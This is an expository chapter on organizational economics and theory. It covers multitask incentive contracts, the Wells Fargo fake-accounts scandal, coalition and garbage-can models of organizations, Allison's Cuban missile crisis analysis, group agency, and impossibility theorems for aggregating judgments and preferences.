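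Holmström and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is the best contract for any job in which time spent on one task directly replaces time on another and the unmeasured task is essential. This holds even if the employer measures the other task perfectly and the employee does not mind risk. The proof assumes, contrary to the simple model, that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

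Few jobs are so extreme, and a milder version of the result applies to most. Let B₁ be the value of a unit of measured effort, B₂ the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and k the amount of unmeasured effort that one unit of measured effort displaces. Ignoring risk, the best bonus rate is B₁ − kB₂. If B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the rate is 0.25, compared with 1 in the one-task model. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus rate should be higher. A school that wants to pay for test scores therefore needs to know whether teaching arithmetic takes time away from encouraging curiosity or makes curiosity easier to encourage.

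Employers can also protect unmeasured work by monitoring it, forbidding competing activities, or putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Holmström and Milgrom found some support for their theory in fast food. Franchise holders, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory predicts this difference because an employed manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's future. Another possible explanation is that people who choose to buy a franchise differ from those who take a salaried job.

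When an organization rewards a proxy measure, a number used in place of the goal it is supposed to track, an employee may also raise the number without doing any useful work. Suppose a bank bases bonuses on new accounts, which an employee can fake. If faking takes as much effort as real work and luck plays no part, the best bonus rate in the linear model is 0.5, because every increase in the rate produces as much fake output as real. If faking takes only a quarter as much effort, the best rate falls to 0.2.

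### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, the pressure was far stronger. Its branches belonged to the Community Bank, a unit that brought in more than half of the company's revenue from 2007 to 2016. The most detailed official account is the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, which the bank admitted to be true. From 1998 the bank increasingly emphasized "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. For years it published the average number of products per household and presented its growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked. The figure also affected some executives' pay. In public, the bank insisted that it sold customers only what they needed.

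The leaders of Wells Fargo's Community Bank raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. Employees called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, managers divided the targets among regions, districts and individual bankers. Scorecards showed everyone's progress each day, and frequent reports ranked districts against one another. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of 250 dollars, rising to 500 dollars for about eleven a day and 800 dollars for thirteen.

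These steps encouraged bankers to time accounts in a way that a linear contract discourages. During its "Jump into January" campaign, the bank raised daily targets for the month, and bankers held back December accounts to count them in January. They also signed up relatives, including one branch manager's teenage daughter, who had 24 accounts.

Thousands of employees went further and broke the law. They forged signatures, opened accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for, and created PINs to activate unwanted debit cards. Some replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses with false ones, which kept customers from learning about the accounts or answering satisfaction surveys.

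The bank tracked the share of new accounts that received a real deposit, to guard against worthless sales. This funding rate fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, which was a useful warning. The rate then became a second proxy that employees gamed by moving a customer's money into an unauthorized account for long enough to earn credit for the sale, a practice known as simulated funding. Arizona's regional head told a district manager to stay above the bank's minimum rate of 87.5 percent and warned of the "opportunity costs" of funding every account.

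Wells Fargo's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015 identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorized, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016). These were only possible cases, because the analysts inferred simulated funding from patterns in the data and did not ask each customer. Roughly 99,000 of the accounts had incurred fees, totaling about 2.4 million dollars. In a 2020 agreement, the bank admitted that it had opened millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts or products between 2002 and 2016.

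In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million. The bank also paid $35 million to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. The bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion in three sharp drops after the news. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle the federal criminal investigation and two related civil actions, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company if it met its obligations for three years. The directors imposed pay cuts and forfeitures of more than $180 million on senior leaders, including the chief executive, John Stumpf, and the head of the Community Bank, Carrie Tolstedt.

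Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. Almost all of those who lost their jobs or resigned worked in branches. Senior managers knew of the problem long before it became public. An internal investigator reported in 2004 that annual cases of sales manipulation had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. That same year Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewarded only daily sales was "asking for trouble". When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 percent of the unit's staff a year for such offences, he saw this as good news because he took it to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly.

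Bonuses may have mattered less than the size of these programmes suggests. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left over sales misconduct, and found frequent mentions of pressure from managers but few of bonuses. The lawyers did not choose the files at random, and employees may have preferred blaming pressure to admitting greed. Still, the finding fits the amounts involved, since a few hundred dollars a quarter is a weak incentive compared with the threat of losing one's job. An economist would therefore have to count that threat as part of b.

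### Whether the bank was incoherent

Wells Fargo trained its staff in ethics, set sales targets they could meet only by cheating, and then dismissed them for cheating. This looks incoherent because one part of the company was undoing the work of another, as when one ministry subsidizes tobacco and another campaigns against it. The bank's structure made this easier. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* described a "fragmented model" in which the heads of business lines acted as if they owned them. The central risk, legal and audit staff deferred to those heads, and nobody with power over the whole company weighed the sales against the harm.

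The Community Bank by itself looks much more coherent if its goal was the published number. It pushed sales volume in thousands of branches for well over a decade. Its annual staff turnover was at least 30 percent from 2011 to 2015, yet newcomers learned the same methods, and employees who moved between branches took the tricks with them. The leaders also protected the number when it no longer matched what it was supposed to track. They knew that up to a tenth of the products it counted had gone unused for a year, and they developed an alternative that counted only active products. They never published it, partly because investors might have asked about past sales.

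The unit does less well on the staff test when it is applied to senior leadership. According to the Department of Justice, the same executive led regional banking from 2002 and the whole Community Bank from 2007 to 2016. The steady direction may therefore have come from her rather than from the organization. The bank dropped its branch sales goals after she lost control of the unit, but it did so amid a public scandal, so the change of leader does not show whether the goals depended on her.

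This is probably best described as a fairly coherent unit pursuing the wrong number inside a less coherent company. In Merton's displacement of goals, officials believe they are doing their duty, whereas many of these bankers knew the accounts were worthless and opened them anyway. No one needed to value the number for its own sake. Executives wanted to satisfy investors, managers wanted to satisfy executives, and bankers wanted to keep their jobs.

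### What incentives cannot fix

The political scientist Gary Miller doubted that better contracts could prevent this misdirection. In *Managerial Dilemmas* (1992), he argued that no incentive system built on self-interest can discipline everyone in an organization, including superiors.

Holmström showed in 1982 that when a team's output depends on everyone's effort and nobody can see who did what, no way of dividing exactly that output among the members makes each of them work as much as would be best for all. Suppose an extra hour of work by either of two partners adds 30 dollars to their joint output and costs the one who works it the equivalent of 20, so the hour is worth working. If they share output equally, the one who works the hour receives only 15 dollars and so chooses not to work it. To persuade both, the partnership would have to give each more than 20 of every 30 dollars that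 either adds, which would take more than 40 dollars.

An outside owner can solve this by paying the team generous bonuses if it reaches a target and nothing if it falls short. But the owner then gains if the team narrowly misses the target. Suppose the target is 1,000 dollars and the bonuses total 900. The owner keeps 100 dollars if the team succeeds, but all 990 if it produces 990. The owner could therefore gain 890 dollars by causing that shortfall, for example by delivering materials a day late, and employees who foresee this have little reason to work for the bonus.

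Miller saw the same difficulty throughout hierarchies. A worker who finds a faster method could earn more at the existing piece rate, but a manager who sees the higher output is tempted to cut the rate. Workers expect this and hide the method. In the book's epilogue, Miller called this the central managerial dilemma, in which managers have short-term reasons to choose inefficient incentives, and employees who know this will not trust them with the information that good decisions require. Wells Fargo's planners made a similar mistake when they set each year's targets above earlier sales that included fraudulent accounts, so cheating in one year raised the pressure in the next.

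Miller proposed political remedies. Leaders have to convince employees that they will keep their promises, or the organization has to adopt rules that limit what superiors can do. Work groups can also enforce norms among their members that no manager could write into a contract.

Many economists accept that trust matters but explain it through self-interest. People who deal with each other repeatedly may keep promises that no court would enforce, because breaking one ends the cooperation. Suppose an owner who has promised not to cut a piece rate could gain 100 dollars now by cutting it, but would then lose 20 a year because workers stopped sharing what they know. If the owner values a dollar next year at 90 cents, the future losses are worth 20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 180, which is more than the gain, so the owner keeps the promise. If the owner expects to sell the firm soon and values next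 year's dollar at 80 cents, the losses are worth only 80, and cutting the rate becomes profitable.

This answer also has limits. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) models an owner who lets an employee choose projects but cannot see which ones are available. Even under the best possible arrangement, profits decline over time as the firm becomes more rigid. Repeated dealings can also settle into lasting distrust, because a worker who starts sharing information alone gains nothing if the manager still cuts rates. The economists' models show when trust can survive, while in Miller's account, leaders are supposed to get people to expect it in the first place. The two accounts are closer than they first appear, but they still differ on whether a firm can rely on self-interest alone once trust exists. Competition between firms does not settle the question, because rivals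 may suffer from the same distrust.

Leadership is a less reliable remedy than Miller's argument may suggest. Wells Fargo's managers worked hard to raise morale. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and branch managers ran between them to report their sales at a whiteboard. Such rituals can commit people to a bad target as easily as to a good one. The bank had more need of Miller's other remedy, a limit on what superiors could demand. Regional leaders had objected to the sales plans for years but had no power to stop the executive who set them.

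## The view that organizations are coalitions rather than agents

Hierarchy and incentives can direct people toward a goal only if somebody at the top has one. The economist Richard Cyert and the organization theorist James March thought that firms usually have no such goal. They wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes the firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never settle which matters most.

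Gibbons, an economist who studied under March, says that Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less so. Gibbons thinks organizations can be both, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real ones.

### Goals that nobody reconciles

Members stay in a coalition because they get something in return. Some get money, but Cyert and March thought promises about policy were just as important. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. This bargain gives the school a direction, which another bargain could change.

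Stock levels are a standard illustration. Suppose a firm sells 500 heaters a month from April to September and 1,500 a month from October to March. The production director wants to make a steady 1,000 a month, which avoids layoffs and overtime but raises the stock from zero in April to 3,000 by the end of September. The sales director wants at least 2,000 heaters in the warehouse all year so that no customer has to wait. The finance director wants no more than 500, because each one ties up 100 dollars.

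No stock level can satisfy both sales and finance, but the firm may never have to face this conflict, because its manager can respond sensibly to each complaint as it comes. In summer the general manager wants to avoid layoffs and lets the stock grow. In October the bank asks about the 300,000 dollars of stock in the warehouse, so the manager halves production. By January the warehouse is empty, customers are complaining and the factory is working overtime.

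Someone who compared the goals could do better. If the firm borrows at 10 percent, keeping one more heater in stock costs 10 dollars a year in interest. If a lost sale costs 40 dollars in profit, the extra heater is worth keeping as long as it saves at least one sale every four years. But none of the three directors has a reason to make this calculation, and any of them might lose by it, so the firm fails the trade-off test year after year.

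Cyert and March called such arrangements the quasi-resolution of conflict. Besides attending to goals one after another, managers can give each department its own decisions, so that nobody has to agree on all of them. They can also use slack, which is whatever coalition members receive beyond what it takes to keep them in the coalition. Sharma's *Organisational Goals* gives as examples fancy offices for managers, above-market wages for workers and discounts for customers. A firm with plenty of slack can keep several otherwise incompatible promises at once.

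Researchers have found some evidence that managers take goals in turn. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of work on organizational conflict, several studies found that firms reacted to poor results on a less important goal only when they were doing well on a more important one. But a study of airlines found that they responded more strongly to poor safety records when their profits were also low, apparently because an accident could then threaten their survival. Their managers seem to have considered safety and profit together, as they would in a firm with one overriding goal.

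Conflict also affects what people tell each other. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their reports to get the decisions they wanted, but they also expected the people reading those reports to correct for the slant. If the sales department expects to sell 1,000 heaters but always forecasts 1,250, and the factory always takes off a fifth, the factory still makes 1,000. Mutual suspicion can therefore produce a consistent plan, at least until someone new in either department takes the numbers literally.

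### Decisions that solve no problem

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", organizations whose members, unlike Cyert and March's managers, may not know what they want. Their preferences are vague and inconsistent, they do not understand how the organization gets its results, and they take part in its decisions only intermittently. The model came from studies of universities, but Cohen and colleagues thought that almost every organization works this way some of the time.

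In their account, a decision depends on how four fairly independent streams happen to meet:

- Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization, from pay to a family crisis.
- Solutions are things that somebody already has to offer, whether or not anyone has asked.
- Participants are the people who could take part in a decision, and who also have other demands on their time.
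- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to decide something, such as whom to hire.

Levine's *In Defense of Institutions as “Garbage Cans”* describes an imaginary professor with a solution of this kind, who consistently argues for creating the same new position. The professor can present the post as the answer to falling enrolment one year and to overcrowded classes the next. The garbage can model gets its name because people throw problems and solutions into whichever choice is open, like rubbish into the nearest can.

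Cohen and colleagues turned this picture into a computer simulation with ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems. It runs for twenty periods, and all the choices and problems appear during the first ten. Solving a problem takes a fixed amount of energy, which participants supply. Solutions enter the program only as a rate, which makes 60 percent of that energy effective. In each period, the program applies three rules:

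1. Each participant works on the choice that is closest to a decision, among those open to that participant.
2. Each problem attaches to the choice that is closest to a decision, among those open to that problem.
3. The organization makes a choice once participants have spent enough energy on it to solve all the problems attached to it.

These rules allow a decision to happen in three ways. Suppose a committee has to appoint a head of department, and two problems have become attached to the appointment: low pay for junior staff and a quarrel about the syllabus. Each takes 2.2 units of energy to solve, so the committee needs 4.4. If its members supply that much, they make the appointment and solve both problems, which Cohen and colleagues call resolution. Suppose instead they have supplied 3 units when a budget meeting comes closer to a decision and both problems move there. The appointment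 now needs no further energy, so the committee makes it without solving either problem, which is called flight. If the committee makes the appointment quickly while both problems are attached to other choices, the decision happens by oversight.

The researchers ran 324 versions, varying the workload, the participants' energy and the rules about which participants and problems could reach each choice. Only about 40 percent of the choices resolved any problems. On average the organization made nine of its ten choices, which would look like success to an outsider who counted decisions, but it left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved.

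Even under the lightest workload, when participants had three times the energy needed to solve every problem, 45 percent of choices happened by flight or oversight, so a lack of energy does not explain why many choices resolve no problems. The structure of the organization mattered more. The share of choices that resolved problems rose from 26 percent when any problem could attach to any choice to 58 percent when each problem could reach only one, although decisions usually took longer. Weber's fixed competences have a similar effect, because they stop people from reopening the same quarrel at every meeting.

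In versions of the model with a hierarchy, important choices were less likely to solve problems than minor ones. Flight and oversight accounted for 86 percent of the important choices that came up early, compared with 54 percent of the unimportant ones. This is one explanation of why major decisions often seem just to happen.

The simulation also casts doubt on the common habit of crediting leaders when an organization recovers. Cohen and colleagues used it to model a large, rich university that runs short of money. The share of the university's choices that resolved problems fell from 68 to 21 percent, then rose to 65 percent as conditions changed, although leadership skill had not changed. They predicted, with some irony, a decade of magazine articles about presidents who had brought peace and progress to their universities.

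The simulated participants are programmed only to work on whatever is nearly finished. The results therefore show that an organization could keep making decisions even if its members had no other goals, but not that real committee members lack them. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, later rebuilt the simulation with solutions as separate objects that have to meet a problem, and reproduced several of its properties. That makes the results less likely to depend on one program, but it is still evidence about simulations. The model fits a faculty meeting much better than a pensions agency, where a claim can reach only one office, whose decision normally settles it.

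### Three readings of the Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) that a government is a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors rather than a single agent. He chose the case of a state in mortal danger, where one would most expect an organization to act as a single agent. He recounted the 1962 crisis three times, each time with a different model of how governments act.

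In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike, which would destroy the missiles and little else. Within a week Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade instead.

In his first reading, Allison treats the United States as one rational actor that compared its options and chose the blockade because it was the best. On this reading, doing nothing would have looked weak, while an air strike would have killed Russians and might have started a war. A blockade showed resolve without immediate bloodshed, left the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to decide what to do next, and risked a clash only in waters where the American navy was far stronger.

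The second reading explains the same choice by organizational routines. When Kennedy's advisers asked the Air Force about a limited strike, its planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. Their manuals classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, so the planners assumed that some could escape and that only extensive bombing would work. Their commander told Kennedy that even then he could not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles. Allison reports that this estimate was wrong. Kennedy had rejected a surgical strike partly because of the manuals' classification, but it became a viable option in the second week of the crisis, when someone checked and found that moving the missiles would take about six days.

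The third reading looks at bargaining among officials. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued against an attack. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which made it awkward for the president to order one. Both men and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen were among the people the president trusted most, unlike many supporters of the strike, including the military chiefs. According to Allison, the blockade emerged from these alliances and arguments and the mistaken estimate, rather than from one mind weighing pros and cons.

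The bargaining reading is the strongest challenge to the idea of the state as an agent. An agent can act on false beliefs, so the Air Force's error mainly explains where the government's beliefs came from, and rejecting the strike was reasonable given those beliefs. But if the choice depended on whom the president trusted, the same government with the same evidence might have bombed Cuba if he had trusted different people.

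The rational-actor reading has a different weakness. It fits almost any choice, because the analyst infers the goals from the behaviour. If Kennedy had ordered the strike, an analyst could have explained that just as easily by saying that the missiles were days from being ready and speed mattered most.

Allison's readings have influenced the study of foreign policy for decades, but historians and political scientists have criticized them. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper and concluded that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Another difficulty is that Kennedy could have overruled all his advisers. Advisers who compete to persuade one person are not bargaining quite as Cyert and March's directors do,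 because none of them can hold out for a concession. It may be more accurate to say that the state had a single decision-maker whom others influenced, which is less coherence than the first reading assumes but more than the third allows.

### Policy made at the front desk

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied frontline workers who deal with the public, such as teachers, police officers and social workers. He argued that their everyday decisions and shortcuts effectively become their agency's policy, whatever its statute requires.

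This follows from the conditions they work in. They need discretion because no rule can cover every family or street fight, and their superiors seldom see them at work. They also have too little time. Suppose a law requires a social worker to visit each of 100 families every month, and each visit takes two hours with its paperwork. The visits would take 200 hours, but the social worker has only 150 and so has to choose 25 families to skip. If one worker skips the families who live furthest away and another skips those who seem to be coping, the agency has two child protection policies that no legislator voted for.

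Lipsky doubted that more money would solve this, because demand for a free public service tends to grow with the supply. Closer supervision also has a drawback. An agency that counts visits will get shorter visits, for the reasons Holmström and Milgrom gave.

Front-line discretion does not always make an agency less consistent, though. People under the same pressure may discover the same shortcuts and teach them to newcomers, so every social worker in a county might end up skipping the distant families. The county would then pass the same-case test while pursuing a policy that its leaders never chose and might not know about. Lipsky's argument alone does not establish how far officials differ from one another, which has to be measured.

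### Useful simplifications and real persons

Many social scientists accept most of this and still model organizations as single actors. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. A botanist can predict roughly where a tree's leaves will grow by assuming that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as possible, although leaves do not try to do anything. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they maximized profits, because those that stray too far from doing so tend to go out of business.

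Kenneth Waltz, an international relations scholar, applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He treated them as unitary actors that want at least to survive, to explain broad patterns such as why states ally against a strong rival. The assumption may work well for that purpose even if it cannot explain why Kennedy preferred a blockade.

Selection is a weaker argument for states than for firms. Waltz noted that many firms go out of business but few states disappear. A badly run heater company may last five years, while a state with contradictory policies can keep them for a century. The argument is weaker still for a government department that has no competitors.

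In *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states really are persons in the sense that they have beliefs and intentions. People successfully predict what states will do by treating them this way, and Wendt thought this success would be a miracle if nothing real lay behind it. He also pointed out that a state persists while its citizens and officials die and are replaced, so it cannot be identical to any particular set of people. He considered whether states might be living organisms or even conscious, but defended those ideas much more cautiously.

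Wendt's first argument depends on how often such predictions succeed and why. When a journalist correctly predicts that "Moscow" will reject a proposal, they may just know the views of one president. Predictions that hold across several leaders of different parties and temperaments are much better evidence for his view. His second argument is sounder but proves less, because a traffic jam, which has no intentions, can also persist while every car in it changes.

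Defenders of group agency also reply that something can have inner conflict and still be an agent. A person may want both to finish a novel and to watch television every evening, attend to these wishes in turn, and never decide how to trade one off against the other. Cyert and March described the firm in almost exactly this way. If this disqualifies the firm as an agent, it disqualifies most people too, and Cyert and March's contrast between individuals, who have goals, and groups, which do not, becomes hard to maintain.

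A bargained goal can also be as stable as a personal conviction. Sharma explains that firms in Cyert and March's theory avoid chaos because people have little time to bargain, and because budgets and past settlements limit what they can reopen. If the three directors in the heater firm agree on a stock of 1,200, write it into the budget and keep to it for ten years, the firm is more consistent than a sole owner who changes the target every month, even though no director wanted that number. How a goal arose is therefore weak evidence of how steadily an organization will pursue it.

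This reply works only when the settlement lasts. When the manager answers one complaint after another, there is no settlement to treat as the firm's goal. Some coalitions reach lasting settlements and others don't, so the coalition view is best understood as a warning that organizations must continually maintain their goals, not as proof that they have none.

### Whether group agents add anything to coordinated people

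Some philosophers deny that even a perfectly consistent group is an agent. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that there are only individuals who coordinate their intentions, and that we gain nothing by adding a further entity. On this view, "Russia is the aggressor" is shorthand for a claim about many people jointly waging a war.

Spiegel builds on the work of Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares the behaviour of apes and young children. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together seem to coordinate only their positions, because each wants the prey for itself and tries to grab it afterwards. In Tomasello's account, early humans learned to form a joint goal with partners they knew, and each took a role in the hunt. Later, when groups became too large for everyone to know each other, people relied on norms that all members of a culture shared.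 Tomasello explains each stage only by what individuals want, know and expect of one another.

A group can form a shared intention or norm by using a rule to combine its members' intentions. If some members want to hunt hares and others antelopes, and the group cannot do both, a majority vote might settle the choice. List and Pettit start from much the same theory of how judgments combine, but they conclude that the result can belong to a group agent, which depends on its members without being identical to them. Spiegel thinks they drew this conclusion from ordinary language and logic, without the sort of evidence that science requires.

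Spiegel's view is economical, and it discourages people from blaming "the company" when particular managers gave the orders. Its weak point is the rule that combines members' choices. In the simulation of countries voting on pollution, a description of the citizens that left out the voting rule would have missed what made a country predictable as a single actor. Spiegel can answer that individuals follow the rule, so it is a fact about them, and that seems right. But then the facts about individuals have to include their offices, votes and procedures, and the list begins to look like a description of the organization.

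Conscripts also pose a problem for Spiegel's claim that all the members of a group must share at least the wish to belong to it. Many conscripts have no such wish, yet an army can still fight with them. If they coordinate to avoid prison, as one could argue, then much of what makes the army act as one is its command structure rather than an intention its members share.

A more modest view is that an organization's goal can guide its members even if only individuals truly have goals. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* asks what such a goal could be, and notes that it can set a direction, influence standards of behaviour and tie lower-level goals together. A goal could do all of this by being written down where people consult it, as the pensions clerk consults the instructions for checking a claimant's age. Spiegel and List might agree on these facts and still disagree about whether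 a group agent exists.

### Where the predictions differ

The dispute between the agent view and the coalition view is easier to test because the two views predict different behavior from an organization.

| Event | If the organization is an agent | If it is a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful department head leaves and a weaker one takes over | Policy stays the same | Policy moves toward what the other departments want |
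| The same issues come up in a different order | The decisions are the same | The decisions depend on who complained last |
| Someone points out that two departments value the same thing differently | The gap shrinks | The gap remains, because closing it would hurt one of them |
| Money runs short | Managers cut whatever contributes least to the goal | Old conflicts surface, and the weakest members lose most |
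| The usual way of reaching a goal stops working | People find another way to the same goal | Each department defends its own routine |

The stated goals and the evidence have to stay the same, as in the test of replacing a committee's chair, because better sales forecasts would give even a perfectly coherent firm a reason to change its stock levels.

The coalition view's most distinctive prediction is that an organization's decisions depend on the order in which demands reach it. If the heater firm's bank had asked its question in April instead of October, the general manager would have kept stocks low from the start, even with the same customers, factory and cost of borrowing. An agent that weighed its goals together would have chosen the same stock level whenever the bank asked.

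The agent view's riskiest prediction is that a firm blocked from one route to its goal will find another. Suppose a new law bans the main type of heater a firm makes. Cyert and March would expect its managers to look for a solution close to the old routines and to protect their own departments. If the firm instead closes its largest factory, retrains the staff and reaches its old profit target by selling insulation, which no department had asked for, the firm's goal explains the result more easily than bargaining among its departments does.

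## Whether many people's judgments and preferences can be combined consistently

Before a firm can look for a new route to its goal, its members have to settle what the goal is. If they disagree, they need an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority voting that turns members' preferences or judgments into the group's. Several theorems show that no such rule can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions in every case. Real organizations whose members disagree can still be consistent, because they routinely break one or another of these conditions. The theorems therefore support the coalition view less than they first seem to, but they help to identify what each organization gives up to be consistent.

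### Three judges and a contract

Suppose a court has to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges see the case as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
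| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers together contradict it. If the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, the defendant pays, but if it votes only on the verdict, the defendant pays nothing. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in the 1980s. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that wants reasons for its decisions.

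A group that votes on premises can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagined a worker-owned company whose workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise wins a majority of two to one, so a vote on the premises approves it.

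The questions need not be decided at the same time. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. If the party refuses to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to saying no, but a majority may say yes. Suppose one member wants to pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another wants to pay for other programmes by cutting defence, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's views are consistent, but majority voting commits the party to more spending than its revenue can cover. An organization that keeps files, as Weber's bureaucracies do, will sooner or later face this problem, because each recorded decision limits later ones.

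If each member is consistent, majority voting never accepts two statements that contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have had to vote for both. Three majorities may have no member in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority judgments can therefore be inconsistent exactly when the agenda contains a set of three or more statements that cannot all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped.

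### The List-Pettit theorem

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent opinions.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
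- Collective rationality: the group accepts each statement or its negation but never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

The theorem assumes at least two members and an agenda that includes two unrelated statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both". To prove it for three members, suppose the first accepts both P and Q, the second only P and the third only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each. A rule that counts all members equally and treats all statements alike must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the group must accept "P and Q", since it has to answer every question, but "P and Q" implies P, which the group has not accepted. In larger groups with an odd number of members, the same argument works after adding pairs of people with opposite views.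 With an even number, a tie on "P and Q" is enough to prove the theorem.

The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so it also covers a two-thirds rule or any other threshold. Later researchers showed that the impossibility holds even if the rule gives some members more weight than others, as long as nobody is a dictator.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result about preferences in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he showed that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all five of his conditions. The rule must handle every set of individual rankings, produce a ranking without circles, and put one option above another whenever everyone does. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two. There must also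 be no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails as a consistent way to combine preferences because it can produce a cycle. The ministry that lost 300,000 dollars to a broker might have three officials choosing a site for its headquarters. One ranks the sites north, east, south; another ranks them east, south, north; and the third ranks them south, north, east. Two of the three prefer north to east, two prefer east to south, and two prefer south to north. If they compare two sites and then put the winner against the third, the order determines which site wins. Starting with north and east leads to south, starting with east and south leads to north, and starting with south and north leads to east. A chair who sets the order can therefore choose the site, and Moen thinks this is how individuals control groups.

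Arrow's last condition is the most controversial. Suppose five officials rank three sites, giving two points for first place and one for second. Three officials rank them north, east, south, and the other two rank them east, south, north. East wins by 7 points to 6. If those two officials move south to last place, north wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about north and east. A points system always produces a ranking, but the ranking can depend on options that have no chance of winning.

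Rankings also leave out how much people care. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless, but other economists have since shown that groups can do better if such comparisons are possible. A firm can often make these comparisons in money, as the heater firm's directors could have done for their stock instead of voting. Accounting therefore offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but only for aims that someone can price.

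### When members differ in patience

Group members who want the same things may still disagree about when to have them. Economists describe patience by a discount factor. Someone with a daily factor of 0.8 values a benefit tomorrow at 80 percent of the same benefit today, and one the day after at 64 percent. People who discount this way are consistent over time, because each passing day changes the value of all future benefits by the same proportion.

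Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, considered a couple they called Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The couple choose whatever gives them the greatest total value. If they can have 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, the totals are

10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5,

so they take the 10. If both dates are one day later, the totals are

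10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35,

so they plan to wait. When the next day comes and they add up their values afresh, the totals are again 20 and 19.5, and they abandon the plan.

Constantine would still always take the 10, and Patience would still always wait. But Constantine cares so little about distant benefits that Patience's preferences dominate the pair's plans for the far future. Together, they discount the first day by a factor of 0.65, the second by about 0.68 and the third by about 0.72. Waiting is worthwhile only if the factor is above 10/15, or about 0.67, so the pair would take the 10 today but would wait if the same choice came later, a pattern economists call present bias.

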